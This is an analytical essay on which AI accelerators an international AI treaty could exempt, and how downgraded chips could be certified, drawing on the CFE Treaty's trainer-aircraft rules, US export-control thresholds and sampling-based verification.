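The better reason to think that large-scale rearming did not happen is that secretly rearming old two-seaters would have brought Russia a political risk and very little military gain. By November 1995 it could have openly added 464 armed aircraft without exceeding its ceiling, and it was short of money to run the aircraft it already had. The record is therefore weak evidence of how well the safeguards would have worked against a state that was at its ceiling and wanted more combat aircraft.

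## Deciding which AI accelerators a treaty could leave uncounted

By 1995 Russia was so far below its aircraft ceiling that it had little reason to abuse the trainer exemption. States under an AI treaty would probably have good reason to abuse an exemption for chips, since AI developers have for years bought almost all the powerful chips they could get. Buyers would turn at once to any accelerator the treaty left uncounted, so negotiators would need to define exempt chips more tightly than the CFE Treaty defined primary trainers.

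### What current proposals would count

The most detailed draft of such a treaty is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴.

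Other governments cannot observe those operations from outside, so the draft relies on tracking chips. It would bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside a monitored facility. The H100 is a data-centre accelerator that Nvidia introduced in 2022, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

A treaty needs some line of this kind because ordinary products such as gaming computers, phones and cars contain chips that can do some AI work, and inspectors could not keep track of every one. But if the treaty counted only the most powerful accelerators, developers could buy large numbers of the next best instead. Scher and colleagues also make exceptions for narrow uses, such as self-driving cars.

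Other researchers have focused on checking compliance. Baker and colleagues' *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six layers of verification for rules on large-scale AI development and deployment. Wasil and colleagues' *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) covers ways to detect unauthorised AI development. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) finds that many of the ideal technical solutions do not exist yet, but that physical inspection of data centres can often take their place.

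These works do not make the comparison with trainer aircraft. The main text of the draft agreement does not mention the CFE Treaty, and the precedents it gives for restricting AI research are nuclear and chemical weapons.

### Scoring a chip

US export controls are the best available test of how a line between counted and uncounted chips would work, because the government has redrawn its own line several times since 2022 and chipmakers have responded. Unlike a treaty, the controls come from one government and restrict sales rather than holdings. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sets out the current scoring method in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025).

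The main score is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-and-add calculations, in trillions per second. The formula doubles it because the industry counts each calculation as two operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 4,800, and so does one that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, the highest score applies.

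The other measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the area in square millimetres of the chip's advanced logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating. For chips designed or marketed for data centres, the two measures combine as follows.

| TPP | Controlled if performance density is |
|---|---|
| Below 1,600 | Not controlled at any density |
| 1,600 to just under 2,400 | 3.2 or more |
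| 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 or more |
| 4,800 or more | Controlled at any density |

New export rules took effect on 19 November 2026. Neither of two law firms' summaries, Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), lists a change to these thresholds among the main changes.

The government added performance density in 2023 to stop companies from wiring together many small chips to match one restricted chip, according to the unsigned Compute Law Blog. The test makes even fairly weak chips expensive to build. A data-centre chip that scores 2,300 escapes control only if its dies cover more than 719 square millimetres, close to the largest single die that factories can make. At 2,400, the area needed rises to more than 1,500 square millimetres, so the maker would have to package two very large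 dies together.

### Chips designed to fit under the line

The first version of the controls, in October 2022, applied only to chips that scored at least 4,800 on a similar measure and exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. Nvidia then sold China the A800, which calculated just as fast but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second, and later the H800, a version of the H100 with a similar cut in connection speed.

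Chinese developers built large systems despite the slower connections. DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. By then the US government had already replaced its original criteria with simpler ones that did not include connection speed (Federal Register, 2023). The A800 and H800 now needed licences, and Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under the new thresholds.

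Nvidia did the same with a gaming chip, the RTX 4090, which scores about 5,300 and so also came under the 2023 rule. It released a version for China, the RTX 4090 D, with about 11 percent fewer processing cores and a score just under 4,800.

Nvidia built what the rules allowed, but a chipmaker that can produce a new version in months can design it to fit any published limit. The CFE Treaty, by contrast, did not define its limit on primary trainers' armament, so manufacturers had no figure to design towards, but other governments also had none to enforce.

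The American government has since tried to prevent this kind of redesign. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lets officials consider sales to China of chips that score below 21,000, which they would previously have presumed to refuse. The policy covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when the rule appeared in January 2026, so a maker can't qualify by designing a new chip to score just under the threshold. The threshold seems to be based on an existing chip, AMD's MI325X, which is one of two examples named in the rule and scores about 20,900 on AMD's published figures.

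### The H100 and the H20

The H20 shows how much the choice of measure matters. The H100 figures below are for the SXM version, which Nvidia sells for large servers. The H20 figures were widely reported when Nvidia introduced the chip and are somewhat less certain.

| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak 16-bit operations, trillions per second | 989 | 148 |
| TPP | 15,824 | 2,368 |
| Die area, square millimetres | 814 | 814 |
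| Performance density | 19.4 | 2.9 |
| Memory, gigabytes | 80 | 96 |
| Memory bandwidth, gigabytes per second | 3,350 | 4,000 |

The H20 has a TPP of 2,368, which is 32 points below the 2,400 threshold, and its density is below 3.2, the level at which a chip with that TPP would be controlled. The H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so the H20 has 15 percent of its TPP, and a buyer would need seven H20s to match one H100's TPP.

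The H20 has 19 percent more memory bandwidth than the H100, which is the rate at which a chip can read its stored data. This matters most when a model is producing text for a user, because the chip has to read the whole model from memory for each word or part of a word. For a 70-gigabyte model answering one user at a time, bandwidth limits the H100 to about 48 of these reads a second (3,350 ÷ 70) and the H20 to about 57. Training depends much more on calculating speed, so the H100 keeps most of its lead there.

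A treaty that used only TPP would therefore treat the H20 as a minor chip, even though it is better than the H100 at some of the work that AI companies pay for. That would be acceptable if the treaty were meant only to limit training, but not if it were also meant to limit how many AI systems a state could run.

The US government came to a similar view. In April 2025 Nvidia told investors that it now needed a licence to ship the H20 to China, and that the requirement also applied to other chips with the same memory or connection bandwidth. The January 2026 policy also uses two measures, requiring a chip to score below 21,000 and have a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Each added measure makes the limits harder to design around but also catches more chips that pose little risk.

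### A line by purpose

A treaty could instead exempt gaming chips, much as the CFE Treaty exempted primary trainers. The American rules do this in part. A chip that its maker neither designed nor marketed for data centres is not controlled if it scores below 4,800. A chip with a higher score may still qualify for a licence exception.

This test closely resembles the one for primary trainers, since both consider the maker's original purpose and set a limit on capability. The American test is firmer because its limit is a number. The word "marketed" lets officials consider brochures and price lists as well as the designer's intentions.

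Purpose alone would be a poor guide to which chips a treaty could exempt. The RTX 4090 is a gaming chip, yet its TPP is more than twice the H20's. It is less useful in large AI systems because it has a quarter of the H20's memory capacity and memory bandwidth and lacks fast connections to other chips. Exempting primary trainers was tolerable for a similar reason, because most were slow and carried little. A gaming exemption would be safe only while gaming chips kept these weaknesses, and a maker could remove them and still sell the chips for gaming.

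Someone also has to decide what a new chip is for. When a chip factory or packaging company exports an advanced logic chip, American rules presume the chip is a controlled data-centre chip. The company can overturn the presumption with a statement of the chip's scores from an approved designer or, in some cases, by showing that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The November 2026 rule narrowed these options for some designers, according to Morrison Foerster. The CFE Treaty had no such default for a new armed trainer, though its type rule had a similar effect for an unarmed MiG-21U.

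The November 2026 rule also contains an exemption based on current use. It restricts data centres that supply computing power to Chinese companies, but Holland & Knight note an exception for "commercial recommender systems", which suggest products or content to users. The exception requires an online report and covers only systems "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for this purpose. The Eastern side wanted such a test for aircraft in 1989, and NATO's objection applies even more strongly to chips, because a data centre can switch to other software in minutes, while an air force needs at least a few hours to move a squadron.

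### A line by named model

If a treaty listed the exempt or counted models, governments would avoid most arguments about scores and purposes. An inspector could read the model number on an accelerator and look it up, as CFE inspectors could identify an L-39 by eye.

The list would be hard to keep current. The CFE parties had still not updated their lists when they met in May 1996, more than five years after signature. That delay was tolerable because air forces keep aircraft for decades. Nvidia went from the A100 to the H100 to its Blackwell chips between 2020 and 2024, so a list that fell five years behind would omit most of the computing power in use. A treaty could reduce this problem by counting every unlisted accelerator until the parties agreed to exempt it. Chipmakers would then want quick decisions, but under a consensus rule one state could indefinitely delay an exemption for a rival's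 product.

A treaty could also adopt the CFE type rule, under which every version of a listed aircraft counted. The H20 uses the same die design as the H100, with much of its calculating capacity unavailable. If a treaty listed "H100 and all its versions", the H20 would count regardless of its score, as an unarmed MiG-21U did. The H800 would count too, as would the A800 if the treaty also listed the A100. Chipmakers would reasonably object that the rule penalised them for selling weaker chips. They would also have an incentive to give the next weak chip its own design, which would take longer than altering an old one but would put the chip outside the rule.

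A list therefore works better as a record of settled cases than as the main test. The parties can apply performance thresholds to a new chip on the day it appears, provided they trust the figures. The American rules use the highest speed the manufacturer claims in its literature, and a state-owned chipmaker under a treaty could claim a lower speed.

### Why weak chips add up

Developers can combine the speed of many accelerators, which weakens the whole comparison with aircraft. An air force cannot combine seven slow L-39 trainers into an aircraft that flies at twice the speed of sound, but a developer can link seven H20s and get roughly the calculating speed of an H100. Large AI systems already consist of thousands of linked chips.

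For example, if H20s run at half their peak speed on 8-bit numbers, each performs 148 trillion operations a second. A single H20 looks harmless because it would take about 214 years to reach Scher and colleagues' limit of 10²⁴ operations, but a thousand of them together would take 78 days.

Linking weak chips is inefficient. By their reported power ratings, seven H20s draw about 2,800 watts, compared with 700 for one H100, and they take up more space. They also lose time exchanging data, and this loss tends to grow with the number of chips. A state relying on exempted weak chips would therefore still be slowed down, and its data centres would be more expensive and easier to notice. But a rich state could afford the extra expense, whereas it could not have made a fleet of L-39s equal to modern fighters however much it spent.

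The CFE negotiators could leave the number of primary trainers unlimited because each additional trainer added so little military capability. But an AI treaty that exempted chips individually, with no limit on the total, would let states lawfully build the systems it was supposed to prevent.

### Limits on groups of chips

A treaty could require exempt chips to be difficult to link. The United States tried this in 2022 with a limit on connection speed, but DeepSeek's use of H800s suggests that a moderate cut is not enough. A much lower limit might work better, but it would also make the chips unsuitable for scientific computing and for running large models that need several chips at once.

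A limit per cluster, meaning a group of linked chips, addresses the problem more directly. Scher and colleagues set such a limit at 16 H100s or their equivalent, but its effect depends on how a treaty measures equivalence. Sixteen H100s have a combined TPP of 253,184, about the same as 107 H20s. But 14 H20s have more memory than the 1,280 gigabytes in 16 H100s, so a limit that also counted memory would allow far fewer H20s in a cluster.

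The United States adopted a cluster limit of its own in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP of computing power, equal to about 758 H100s. The limit also applies across "linked data centers" that work as a single pool, so companies cannot avoid it by dividing the chips between buildings. Later changes of use are also covered.

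That limit is far too high for the purposes of Scher and colleagues, because 758 H100s running at half their peak speed would pass 10²⁴ operations in about 15 days. It also appears to miss clusters built from chips that are exempt from the export controls. According to Morrison Foerster, the licence requirement covers chips that are already subject to those controls and equipment that contains them. On the figures above, the H20 falls below the control thresholds, so a data centre that used only H20s would apparently need no licence under this rule, however many it had. To limit the total computing power of a cluster, a treaty would have to count chips that are individually exempt.

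If the treaty included gaming chips, inspectors would have to find chips it was meant to let them ignore. About 48 RTX 4090s have the same TPP as 16 H100s, so an internet café with 50 gaming computers could exceed a 16-H100 limit, depending on how the treaty defined a link between chips. If ordinary office networks counted as links, the rule would cover thousands of harmless businesses and universities. If they did not, a state could avoid the limit by spreading its chips among many small sites, though training would be slower.

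Scher and colleagues would look for hidden clusters through sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers, intelligence and challenge inspections. Governments and companies would have to reveal a good deal about sites that turned out to hold no hidden clusters. The case studies in *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) suggest that how much intrusion states accept may depend on how dangerous they think the technology is.

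A treaty could also cap the number of exempt chips, as the CFE Treaty capped reclassified trainers at 550 per state. Other states could then calculate the worst case. A million exempt H20s would add as much TPP as about 150,000 H100s. The United States has written similar caps into its export rules. According to JD Supra, one exception in the January 2025 rules limited the total TPP that each recipient could import in a calendar year. The government never enforced those rules and has now rescinded them. The January 2026 policy limits shipments of a product to China to half the amount sold for use in the United States. A cap requires someone to count every sale, which is feasible for data-centre chips but much harder for gaming chips that shops sell to the public.

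Any fixed limit also weakens as developers learn to train models with less computing power. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall by a factor of three each year. To give the same protection, a limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to about five after one year, fewer than two after two years and 0.6 after three. By then a home computer with two RTX 4090s would exceed it. The draft would therefore restrict research that makes training more efficient, though Scher and colleagues themselves call this "normally a bad idea".

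## Downgrading an accelerator and certifying the result

Performance thresholds influence future chip designs, but a treaty would also have to deal with the accelerators that already exist. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. The CFE negotiators let states reclassify some existing two-seat fighters, and an AI treaty could likewise let owners exclude chips from the count after removing the functions that matter most for large-scale AI. Several works on chip verification propose parts of such a procedure, but the procedure as a whole is an inference from the CFE protocol.

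### The functions that would have to go

A MiG-21U could fly as well as before after its weapon controls were removed, because its fighting equipment was largely separate from its flying equipment. An accelerator, by contrast, uses the same circuits to multiply matrices (grids of numbers) whether it is training a prohibited model or running a permitted one. Downgrading can therefore limit how much AI work a chip does, but it is a poor way to control which kind. The obvious targets are the links between chips, the fast memory and the matrix arithmetic.

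The links between chips are the most attractive target for downgrading because a chip without them still runs at full speed on its own, so an owner whose models fit on one chip would lose little. The first American controls targeted links because chips with fast links are especially suited to networking in data centres and supercomputers, according to Fortune (2023).

The limit would have to be very low, since DeepSeek trained a leading model on H800s. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes an idea from a US government request for comment to limit chips to less than 1 gigabyte a second outside an approved group. At that speed, a chip would need more than a minute to send 70 gigabytes, which an A800 could send in under 0.2 seconds.

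Even this might not work for long. According to Ansari, startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) on chips spread across continents and connected at ordinary internet speeds. He found no published analysis of which limit would stop the largest training runs while still allowing scientific computing.

Slower memory would restrict a chip even when it works alone. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026) simulated an A100 running language models and restricted different parts of the chip. They took separate measurements for reading the user's prompt, which the chip does in large batches, and for writing the reply, which it does piece by piece.

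| Change to the chip | Phase it slowed most | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|
| On-chip network at an eighth of its clock speed | Reading | 87% |
| Shared cache (a small, fast on-chip memory) at an eighth of its size | Reading | Up to 80% |
| Shared cache eight times slower to respond | Writing | 80% |
| Main memory at an eighth of its clock speed | Writing | 68% |

These results are only a rough guide for a treaty. Ma and colleagues designed the limits as a temporary way to slow future chips, and they did not simulate training. Training probably resembles the reading phase, because it also processes a lot of text at once. If so, a smaller cache would slow training considerably, while a slower response from the cache would mostly slow replies.

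They chose not to disable the arithmetic units because that would cost more to build and harm other kinds of work more. A treaty might accept that harm, since AI needs arithmetic. The H20 shows that a maker can sell a chip with much of its computing capacity unavailable, but its owner did not have to make the change.

None of the simulated cuts would be enough alone. Scher and Thiergart suggest that safeguards should aim to make a prohibited training run take more than 100 times as long. An 87 percent loss of speed makes the same work take about eight times as long, and an owner could largely make up for the slowdown by using eight such chips together. A treaty would therefore also have to restrict the links between chips, so that owners could not easily combine the weakened ones.

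### Ways to remove a function

The table ranks five methods from the easiest to undo to the hardest. The ranking is an inference from the hardware-security literature, which mostly discusses chips that makers have not yet built.

| Method | Undoing it | Checking it |
|---|---|---|
| Slower cables or network settings | Easy, by refitting the equipment | Easy while someone is watching |
| Firmware limit | Possible for a skilled owner | Hard, because the chip looks unchanged |
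| Cutting or removing connections on the circuit board | Slow repair work on each board | Easy, by eye |
| Blown fuses inside the chip | Very hard | Needs a speed test and trust in the design |
| Cutting the silicon itself | Hardest | May require opening the chip |

Changes to network equipment could come first. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) estimates that link limits of this kind would take less than a year, though building them into chips would make them more reliable. Ansari also considers external limits feasible in the near term but calls limits inside the chip speculative. An owner can reinstall fast cables in an afternoon, so this method suits a site with permanent monitoring.

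*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) proposes an update to firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip, that would make some existing chips stop working without a valid licence. It estimates that the update could be ready within a year. The paper says a firmware-only limit is "not fully secure" but might make workarounds unreliable or very expensive. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024) reports that a startup defeated a software restriction on direct communication between consumer graphics cards. A government would have far more resources than a startup, so firmware alone would be a weak basis for exempting a chip permanently.

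A fuse in a chip is a tiny connection that an electric current can permanently break. Ansari describes proposed designs in which a chip would blow its own fuses if someone tried to tamper with it. A treaty could use fuses more selectively, to switch off only the links, but the maker would have to say whether chips already in use have suitable fuses. To restore the links, the owner would have to alter the finished chip. The tools for this are getting cheaper, according to O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, but altering thousands of chips would still be much more work than altering one.

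Physical cutting works best for links, because their signals leave the chip through the circuit board, where an inspector can see a gap. The H100's fast memory is in the same package as the processor, and its arithmetic units are in the silicon, so an owner who tried to cut either could easily ruin the chip.

The best combination for disabling links would probably be to blow the fuses and cut the board connections. Inspectors could see the cut, and an owner would have to reverse both changes to restore the links. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* likewise combines independent layers of verification.

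Nvidia has already sold chips with reduced links. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) describes the A800 and H800 as "basically identical" to the unrestricted versions apart from slower connections and, for the H800, weaker high-precision arithmetic. Nvidia claimed that the A800 could not "be programmed to exceed" the export limit, according to *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban* in AI Business. But the A800 was a new product, which eeNews Europe reports went into production in the third quarter of 2022. The A800 shows that a maker can apply a limit at the factory, which is easier than altering chips already in customers' data centres.

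### Eligible models and a cap

The CFE procedure gives a treaty on accelerators seven steps to adapt.

| Step | Possible rule for accelerators | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible models | List existing chips and the functions each must lose | Inference from the CFE list |
| Cap | Limit the computing power that owners could restore | Inference from the cap of 550 |
| Technical package | Send design data, test results and sample chips in advance | Inference, with design reviews from Scher and Thiergart |
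| Alteration | Use an approved method while inspectors watch | Scher and colleagues, for destroying chips |
| Certification | Record serial numbers and test a random sample | Partly from Scher and colleagues and Scher and Thiergart |
| Time to object | Keep counting disputed chips, but set a deadline | Inference from the CFE's 30-day rule |
| Later checks | Use seals, transfer notices and repeat tests | Ansari and Scher and colleagues, for chips in general |

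The CFE practice of listing exact models would suit chips well, because the downgrading work would differ from one chip to another. But the CFE list was final, and that rule would not suit chips. Scher and colleagues note that AI chips typically last only a few years in use, so a closed list would soon cover few working chips. If the list stayed open, however, a maker could design a chip that was easy to downgrade and easy to restore. To guard against this, the parties could reopen the list every year but admit only models already on sale at the previous review.

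The draft by Scher and colleagues might slow turnover, because it would restrict research on better AI chips and allow limits on their production. Makers could also build controls into any new chips. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of security blocks through a chip to prevent unauthorised use. Downgrading would matter most in the years before such chips replace those already in use. According to the paper, new hardware takes years to design and longer to displace existing hardware.

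A cap could also apply to chips, but the CFE percentage would be far too high. The 550 trainers that one state could reclassify equalled about 8 percent of a group's ceiling. The same share of 20.2 million chips is about 1.6 million. If each matched an H100, they could form 100,000 clusters of 16, the largest size that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored.

The cap should therefore be much lower and count each chip at the computing power it would have if its owner restored it. Ten thousand downgraded H100s would count as 10,000 full-speed H100s, no matter how slow they had become.

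### The technical package and the alteration

One technical package per chip model would make sense, as it did for each version of an aircraft. Photographs would show a cut connector but would be little help in finding one disabled circuit among the H100's 80 billion transistors. The package would need speed tests from before and after the alteration, along with altered and unaltered chips for other governments to examine. Those governments would probably need months to examine them, rather than the six weeks that the CFE protocol allowed.

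An air force could take apart its own aircraft and describe what it found, but a company that buys accelerators does not have their design files. The designer would have to supply them, perhaps for a customer in a rival country. O'Gara and colleagues expect companies to worry that even mechanisms that report a chip's activity could leak intellectual property, and a full design would reveal much more.

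The CFE practice of sending the package to every party therefore does not suit chips. A small international technical staff could instead inspect the files on the designer's premises. Scher and colleagues propose similar protections for companies' training data, including supervised access, a log of who saw what, and safeguards against copying.

A state-controlled designer could include a secret way to turn the links back on, and even full access might not reveal it. According to O'Gara and colleagues, the complexity of modern chips makes it harder for attackers to locate security features, but also for inspectors to detect malicious circuits. For this reason, Scher and Thiergart suggest that states may have to examine one another's designs and test finished chips. A cut on the circuit board gives some protection because no secret command can reconnect it.

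The CFE protocol let owners choose the method, work without inspectors and keep the removed parts. An AI treaty should not allow this, because inspectors can see much less in a finished accelerator than in an open cockpit. Scher and colleagues' rules for destroying chips are a better model because they require approved methods and oversight, and prohibit owners from salvaging components without permission.

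The CFE rule that a trainer counted until its certification was complete carries over directly to AI chips. Scher and colleagues would likewise treat broken or surplus chips as working ones until inspectors had certified their destruction. Without that rule, an owner could declare a warehouse of H100s "awaiting alteration" and leave them out of the count.

### Certifying by serial number

CFE notices gave the manufacturer's serial number of every certified trainer. Scher and colleagues propose a register of chips in large clusters, listing their locations and, where available, their serial numbers. States would submit it within 120 days and update it at least every 90 days. The register could also record any functions a chip had lost. Ansari rates chip registries as feasible in the near term.

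A serial number on a label is weak proof of identity if someone can move the label to another chip. A secret digital key inside the chip would be better. The H100 has one, but Scher and Thiergart say it is unclear how well the key is protected. Inspectors would probably have to combine the serial number, the key and a physical seal.

They would also need the right to switch the equipment on and test it, which CFE inspectors did not have. A team could put the chip in its own machine, run its own software and measure the speed of the links, memory and arithmetic. At an hour per chip, testing a million chips would take about 500 inspectors a year of work, so the inspectors would have to test a sample.

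### How many chips to test

Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors confirm the presence of a random sample of the chips that a data centre has declared. The same approach could show whether owners had really downgraded their chips. If a fraction p of a large stock is bad, meaning not really downgraded, and inspectors test n chips at random, their chance of finding at least one bad chip is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

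Each chip has a probability of 1 − p of being properly downgraded, so (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that all n of them are. To find the sample needed for a given P, the formula becomes:

n = ln(1 − P) ÷ ln(1 − p)

Suppose 1 percent of the stock is bad and inspectors want a 95 percent chance of catching at least one bad chip. Then n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.99), or 298.1, so they need to test 299 chips. The number is practically the same for a stock of 1 million as for 20 million, which makes sampling attractive for a treaty on chips.

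The calculation assumes that the test catches every bad chip. If a hidden function let half of the bad chips pass, only 0.5 percent of the stock would fail the test, and inspectors would need 598 tests. If every bad chip could detect the test and slow down during it, no number of tests would be enough.

The inspectors must also be able to pick any chip on the register. Suppose an owner spreads its stock evenly over 100 sites and puts all the bad chips in one of them. A team that tests 300 chips, 100 at each of three sites, has only a 3 percent chance of visiting the site with the bad chips. To have the full 95 percent chance of finding a bad chip, inspectors would have to draw 299 serial numbers at random from the whole register and reach those chips, wherever they were, before the owner could swap them.

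A clean sample could still miss serious cheating. One percent of a million H100s is 10,000 chips. Running at half their peak speed on 8-bit numbers, they could perform 10²⁴ operations, the draft treaty's limit for a training run, in about 28 hours. If the million included only 17 unaltered H100s, one more than the draft allows outside monitored sites, inspectors would have to test about 162,000 chips for a 95 percent chance of finding one.

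Some tests might also destroy the chip, for example if inspectors had to open it to check a cut in the silicon. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 for an H100, destroying a sample of 299 would cost around $9 million. The owner of a large stock could afford that, but it would be excessive for a university with 500 chips.

### Objections and later checks

It makes sense to keep counting disputed chips, as the CFE parties did with disputed trainers. But the CFE protocol set no deadline for settling disputes, and that omission would do more harm with chips. A trainer could still fly during a dispute, whereas a disputed accelerator might have to stay in a monitored site or remain switched off. In that case, a one-year dispute would use up a quarter of a four-year working life.

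One objection could also apply to every chip of the same model, perhaps hundreds of thousands. The treaty could require a second inspection within 60 days, after which the certification would stand unless inspectors had found a fault. But under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China could each veto the technical body's decisions, so a deadline would help only if the treaty protected it from that veto.

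Later checks could rely on seals over the cut connections. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish "tamper-proof" measures, which no relevant attacker can defeat, from "tamper-evident" ones, which let an inspector see quickly that someone has tried. Ansari argues that a treaty should aim for tamper evidence, which he associates with the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency has more than 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities, according to Scher and colleagues. Sealing a million chips individually would take many more. Inspectors could seal whole racks instead, but operators would still have to open them to replace failed chips.

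The treaty should also fill two gaps in the CFE rules. Inspectors should be able to visit any registered site, even one with no counted chips. A restored accelerator should count again at once, and the rest of its batch should count until inspectors have checked that batch. Scher and colleagues would require 14 days' notice before anyone moved AI chips, which would help inspectors keep track of certified ones.

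A foreign air force had to obtain a MiG-21U to use it, but a chip can be rented over the internet from another continent. Scher and colleagues would let outside states rent chips in member countries because inspectors would be monitoring those chips. Downgraded chips outside monitored sites would lack that safeguard, and one customer could rent thousands of them from different owners. Owners could be required to check their customers' identities, but Ansari warns that a customer can split its work among several providers. A certificate should therefore cover only the chip's physical condition, and separate limits should apply to anyone who combines many chips.

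### Downgrading, destroying or monitoring

Monitored sites let owners keep the full value of their chips while inspectors watch how they use them. Koopmanschap and Barten consider such a regime technically sufficient because the operator can, as a reliable last resort, cut the power to the whole site from one place if inspectors can't tell what the chips are doing. Scher and colleagues also prefer monitoring, which they consider the only feasible option at present short of destroying existing chips. But inspections must continue indefinitely, and a state that expelled the inspectors would have a large stock of powerful chips ready to use.

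Destruction removes that danger. A state that wanted to break the treaty would first have to build a chip industry, which would be slow and conspicuous. Inspectors would not have to recheck destroyed chips or worry about hidden functions. Scher and colleagues nevertheless decided that the extra delay was not clearly worth losing all the useful work AI chips can do. Destruction makes most sense for surplus chips that a treaty's members would otherwise pay to guard.

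The case for downgrading is strongest for older chips whose owners, such as hospitals or small laboratories, need only modest performance and cannot easily accept permanent monitoring. As with the Soviet trainers, the owner keeps something useful and the other parties take a limited risk. But the owner could reverse the alteration, many downgraded chips could together still provide substantial computing power, and the treaty parties would have to pay for both the alteration and years of checks.

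Downgrading, monitoring and verified destruction apply only to chips that a state declares. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them, but identified the facilities that house only 15 percent of the total. They think satellites may miss data centres with fewer than about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Downgrading could make this problem worse. Finding 200 H100s in an office building proves a violation if no large group of them may exist outside a monitored site, but if downgraded H100s are legal in ordinary buildings, inspectors must first check the serial numbers and test the chips.

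Downgrading is therefore most promising inside monitored sites. Scher and colleagues would let the treaty's technical body restrict link speed, memory bandwidth and arithmetic there, so that chips could run existing models but would be poorly suited to training new ones. Easily reversible methods such as slow cables would be good enough, because inspectors would be present to notice a change and the chips would still count under the treaty. A full CFE-style exemption would need a permanent alteration that inspectors could verify, and nobody has yet shown that owners can make one on the accelerators they already have.
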